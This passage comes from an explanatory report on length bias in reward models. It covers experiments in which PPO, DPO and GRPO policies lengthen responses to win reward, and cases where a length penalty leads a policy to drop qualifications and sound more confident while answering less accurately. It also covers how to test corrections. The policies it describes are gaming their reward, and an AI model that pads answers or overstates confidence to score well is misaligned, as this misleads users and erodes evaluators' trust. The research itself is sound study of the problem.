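If the correlation were still 0.5, rewarding length would raise the quality gain by a third. At 0.1, the value assumed earlier for responses from one model, rewarding length adds almost nothing to quality but makes the growth in length nearly eight times as large. If the policy's longer responses are worse, rewarding length lowers quality. The formula also assumes that the correlation stays fixed during training, but a real policy can learn kinds of padding that the reference model seldom produced.

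DPO shows the same difference between collected pairs and new responses. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites measurements by Park and colleagues (2024), who found that DPO's implicit reward correlated weakly with length on the preference data but substantially on responses sampled from the trained policy. Even after they added a length penalty to the loss, length explained 19% to 37% of the variance in reward on those samples in 11 of 12 settings.

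*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) compared a frozen reward model with one updated throughout policy training. The reward model is trained to tell expert responses from the policy's, so it uses no preference pairs. When the researchers froze it, the policy's average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, and the model eventually scored the policy's responses above the experts'. When they kept updating it on the policy's new responses, the average grew only from 553 to 648 tokens, and the resulting policy won 84.2% of direct comparisons with the policy trained on the frozen reward. Updating can also correct other faults in the reward, so length may not explain the whole difference in quality.

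### How much of the reward gain came from length

In 2023, Singhal and colleagues measured how much of a policy's higher reward came from writing longer responses. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on rewards learned from the WebGPT, Stack and RLCD datasets, using PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm at the time. They grouped responses from before and after training by length, in 20-token ranges, and calculated the increase in average reward within each group. The non-length reward gain is the average of these increases, weighted by the number of responses in each group.

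Suppose a policy's short responses earn a reward of 0 before training and its long ones earn 1. Training raises both rewards by 0.1 and increases the share of long responses from 20% to 80%. The average reward then rises from 0.2 to 0.9, a gain of 0.7. The non-length reward gain is 0.1, or 14% of the total.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
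| Average tokens after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Total reward gain | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Non-length share of the gain | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Non-length share, stronger penalty on divergence | 15.1% | 56.5% | 19.1% |

On WebGPT and Stack, few responses from before training were as long as those from after, so the within-group comparisons had little data. The researchers repeated the test with a stronger penalty on divergence, which kept the lengths closer together. The share on WebGPT was still only 15%. Stack's share may be higher because its responses were already near the length limit, which left the policy less room to gain reward by writing more.

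These shares describe reward, and quality may have changed differently. If a policy adds useful facts and its responses get longer, the method attributes the extra reward to length. If the policy learns to get a higher reward by using bold text at the same length, the method counts the increase as non-length gain.

Whether PPO lengthens responses depends on the reward. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model for harmlessness, its scores correlated with length at about −0.3, and the policy trained on it did not produce longer responses. With the three helpfulness rewards, they tried penalising length, rescaling the reward, leaving long responses out of training and strengthening the penalty on divergence. Several of these runs failed to raise the reward. In the rest, responses were usually shorter than after ordinary PPO, but always longer than before training.

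### Training on length alone

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the learned reward with one that depends only on length:

reward = 1 − | length / L − 1 |.

The reward peaks at a target length L, which they set to 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. As another baseline, they sampled eight responses from the starting model and kept the longest. The table shows how often each method beat an ordinary response from the starting model, with average length in tokens in brackets.

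| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on the learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO on length alone | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO on length alone, no penalty on divergence | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight responses | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

A policy trained on a reward that ignored the content of the responses did about as well as one trained on a reward learned from tens of thousands of preference pairs. But the judges were simulated annotators built on OpenAI models, and the researchers warn that these may be biased toward length. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) likewise describes GPT-4 as a judge biased toward verbose answers. If the judges reward length, both policies will look better than they are.

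Such a bias can't explain all of the results. On WebGPT, the policy trained on length alone won 56% of its comparisons with 118 tokens per response, while the longest of eight responses won only 48% with 141 tokens. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty on divergence discourages repetitive filler, so the policy has to reach the target length by describing more. Training for length may therefore have improved the responses somewhat. It is clearer that the learned rewards added little beyond what training for length achieved.

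Later and larger models have the same problem. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, an algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Training doubled the average response length on the Arena-Hard-Auto benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With the paper's rescaled reward, the average length was 1,178 tokens after training and the benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 92.8, so a large improvement did not require longer responses.

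### A length penalty with side effects

An obvious remedy is to subtract points for length during training. *Reward Bias Substitution* tested this on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using GRPO, prompts from UltraFeedback and an eight-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. The policy received

reward model's score − λ · (number of tokens / 100).

The researchers trained four policies at each of three values of λ. They then tested the policies on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge benchmark, and on general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, where the policies had to write free-form answers and include a confidence estimate.

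| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

The penalty shortened responses as intended, but at λ = 8 the policy was wrong more often and slightly more confident. Training without the penalty caused neither change. The paper calls the effect of the penalty reward bias substitution, meaning that a fix for one bias leads the policy to exploit another feature that the reward model scores highly. The paper's explanation is that qualifications make uncertain answers longer. Earlier studies found that reward models give higher scores to confident wording, so a policy penalised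 for length can increase its reward by leaving qualifications out.

This explanation fits the rise in confidence better than the much larger 15-point fall in accuracy, because dropping a qualification doesn't make a right answer wrong. The penalty may have damaged open-ended answering in some other way that doesn't show up on MMLU, where the answer is only a letter. The paper also did not check whether the reward model gave confident responses higher scores in these runs.

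The size of the effect is uncertain too. The 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%, and the changes at λ = 4 could be due to chance. The experiment covers one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. Without the penalty, responses grew by only 12 tokens, perhaps partly because training capped them at 256. The penalty therefore had little verbosity to correct, and the results may be better evidence about penalising length unnecessarily than about correcting a strong length heuristic.

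In a related experiment discussed in *Reward Bias Substitution*, Miao and colleagues (2025) applied a length penalty to three larger policies. The policies' win rates still declined late in training, and the remaining fault was that they refused too often. The side effect of a penalty may thus depend on which other features the reward model scores highly.

### Why a fixed test set cannot certify a fix

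Researchers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no score computed on such a set can establish that the correction will work, even if the researchers know the true quality of every response.

The proof relies on the starting policy. Suppose only true quality matters, but a reward model adds quality, length and confidence with equal weights, and a correction removes the length term. By the formula for the best policy, this changes each feature's average by minus its covariance with length in the starting policy's responses, divided by β. In the test set, the correction appears to affect only length because the three features are unrelated there. The table adapts the proof, with β = 1 and standard deviations of 1.

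| Length–confidence correlation in the starting policy | Length–quality correlation in the starting policy | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful fix |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better quality, inflated confidence |
| −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

All four cases use the same reward model, correction and test set, so their test-set scores are identical. The correction goes too far when the starting policy's longer responses really are better.

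Test sets are still useful despite the theorem. If the test responses come from the starting policy, a developer who knows β can reweight them to estimate the effects of training. The estimate becomes unreliable if training favours responses that the starting policy rarely wrote. Test scores also predict results to some extent. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites Wen and colleagues (2025), who trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise. The models' accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the quality of the responses they selected from several candidates, and 0.61 with the quality of policies trained by PPO.

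### Two corrections under selection

*Reward Bias Substitution* also retested Huang and colleagues' subtraction of the average score at each length and *One Bias After Another*'s removal of a length direction, both described earlier. A small Llama model generated 64 responses to each prompt, and each of five reward models selected the response it scored highest, with and without the corrections. This best-of-64 selection stands in for training a policy and takes less compute.

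On AlpacaEval prompts, the subtraction cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 when the researchers pooled responses to all the prompts. But a reward model picks among responses to the same prompt. Within prompts, the correlations, which the table reports without signs, became slightly stronger on average.

| Average over five reward models | Uncorrected | Average at each length subtracted | Length direction removed |
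|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation within a prompt, AlpacaEval | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Correlation within a prompt, grade-school mathematics | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Accuracy of chosen answers, grade-school mathematics | 62.1% | 61.2% | 62.8% |

After the subtraction, four of the five reward models favoured shorter responses on AlpacaEval, and all five favoured longer ones in mathematics. Accuracy in mathematics fell from 71.5% to 67.9% for the reward model from the Allen Institute for AI.

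Removing the length direction worked better on average, but it also made the Allen Institute model's choices worse on AlpacaEval, where the corrected choices won 46.2% of comparisons against the uncorrected ones. The two papers share three authors, and the retest used one untuned setting for the subtraction, so the comparison between methods is less reliable than the finding that a pooled correlation can mislead.

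### What thirty published fixes measured

*Reward Bias Substitution* surveyed 30 papers on correcting biases in preference learning. In five, at least one setting made the policy's responses worse, though for two of these the evidence comes from the best-of-64 retest. For example, Park and colleagues' length penalty for DPO lowered one win rate on summaries from about 56% to 45%. Data balancing had mixed results in Singhal and colleagues' experiments, where the policy trained on balanced data won 57% of comparisons with the ordinary PPO policy on Stack but only 44% on RLCD.

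Another 12 papers reported better policies but did not measure enough side effects to rule out substitution. They include the papers on Kim and colleagues' rewritten pairs, Cai and colleagues' length instructions, and the bias-fitting method. The remaining 13 did not isolate how the correction affected a policy's quality. None of the 30 measured how confident the trained policy sounded.

According to the survey, no paper had certified its fix. That standard is demanding because it requires measuring every irrelevant feature that might change, so failing to meet it doesn't mean the 12 apparent successes are false. But many of them measured success by an AI judge's preferences, and Llama's steady MMLU score shows that a single measure can miss a loss elsewhere.

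### Checking a re-paired or length-matched dataset

*Reward Bias Substitution* recommends testing a correction on responses that the reward model selects or a policy learns to write, and tracking at least quality, length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Re-pairing or matching changes the whole reward model through retraining, so there is no single correction to examine. The paper points out that comparing the resulting policies still works, because the comparison needs only their responses.

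To test a length-matched dataset, the developer could train three reward models: one on the original pairs, one on the matched pairs and one on a random subset of the original pairs the same size as the matched set. The random subset separates the effect of matching from that of having less data. The developer then uses each model to select from the same 64 responses per prompt, sampled from the policy they plan to train. If the responses selected with the matched model are shorter than those selected with the other two and at least as good, matching has probably helped.

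The developer should measure quality with a method that doesn't share the suspected bias, such as a program that checks mathematics answers. Results should be reported separately for prompts that call for detail and prompts that call for brevity, since a length penalty could help with one kind and harm the other. A correlation between length and reward that is closer to zero is not always an improvement. *One Bias After Another* found that its correction raised one reward model's rank correlation from 0.37 to 0.44, and attributed this to undoing part of an earlier overcorrection.

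The next step is a short reinforcement learning run with each reward model. *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends reporting the spread of the scores, because halving every score has the same effect as doubling β. Matched pairs may differ less in quality and so produce a reward model with a narrower range of scores. The policy would then change less during training, and its responses would grow less, even if the reward model weighted length against quality the same way. Rescaling the scores of all three reward models to the same standard deviation removes this effect, which could be mistaken for a weaker length bias. Best-of-64 selection isn't affected by the scale of the scores, because it depends only on their ranking.

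The paper also recommends using at least two starting policies from different model families. To study length, one should be wordy and the other terse, since length and quality may be related differently in their responses. The developer should compare the trained policies' quality at equal lengths, as in the non-length reward gain but with true quality in place of reward. The developer should also track headings and bold text, since length matching does not control for them.

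*Reward Bias Substitution* suggests applying a correction at several strengths to find out whether it is too strong. The developer can vary the largest length difference allowed in length matching, or the share of same-model pairs in re-pairing. If the policy's quality is highest at an intermediate setting, the full correction is too strong.

With DPO, the developer can skip the reward models and compare policies trained on the three datasets. Accuracy on the collected pairs is a poor guide here, as Curci and colleagues found with their single-pair datasets.
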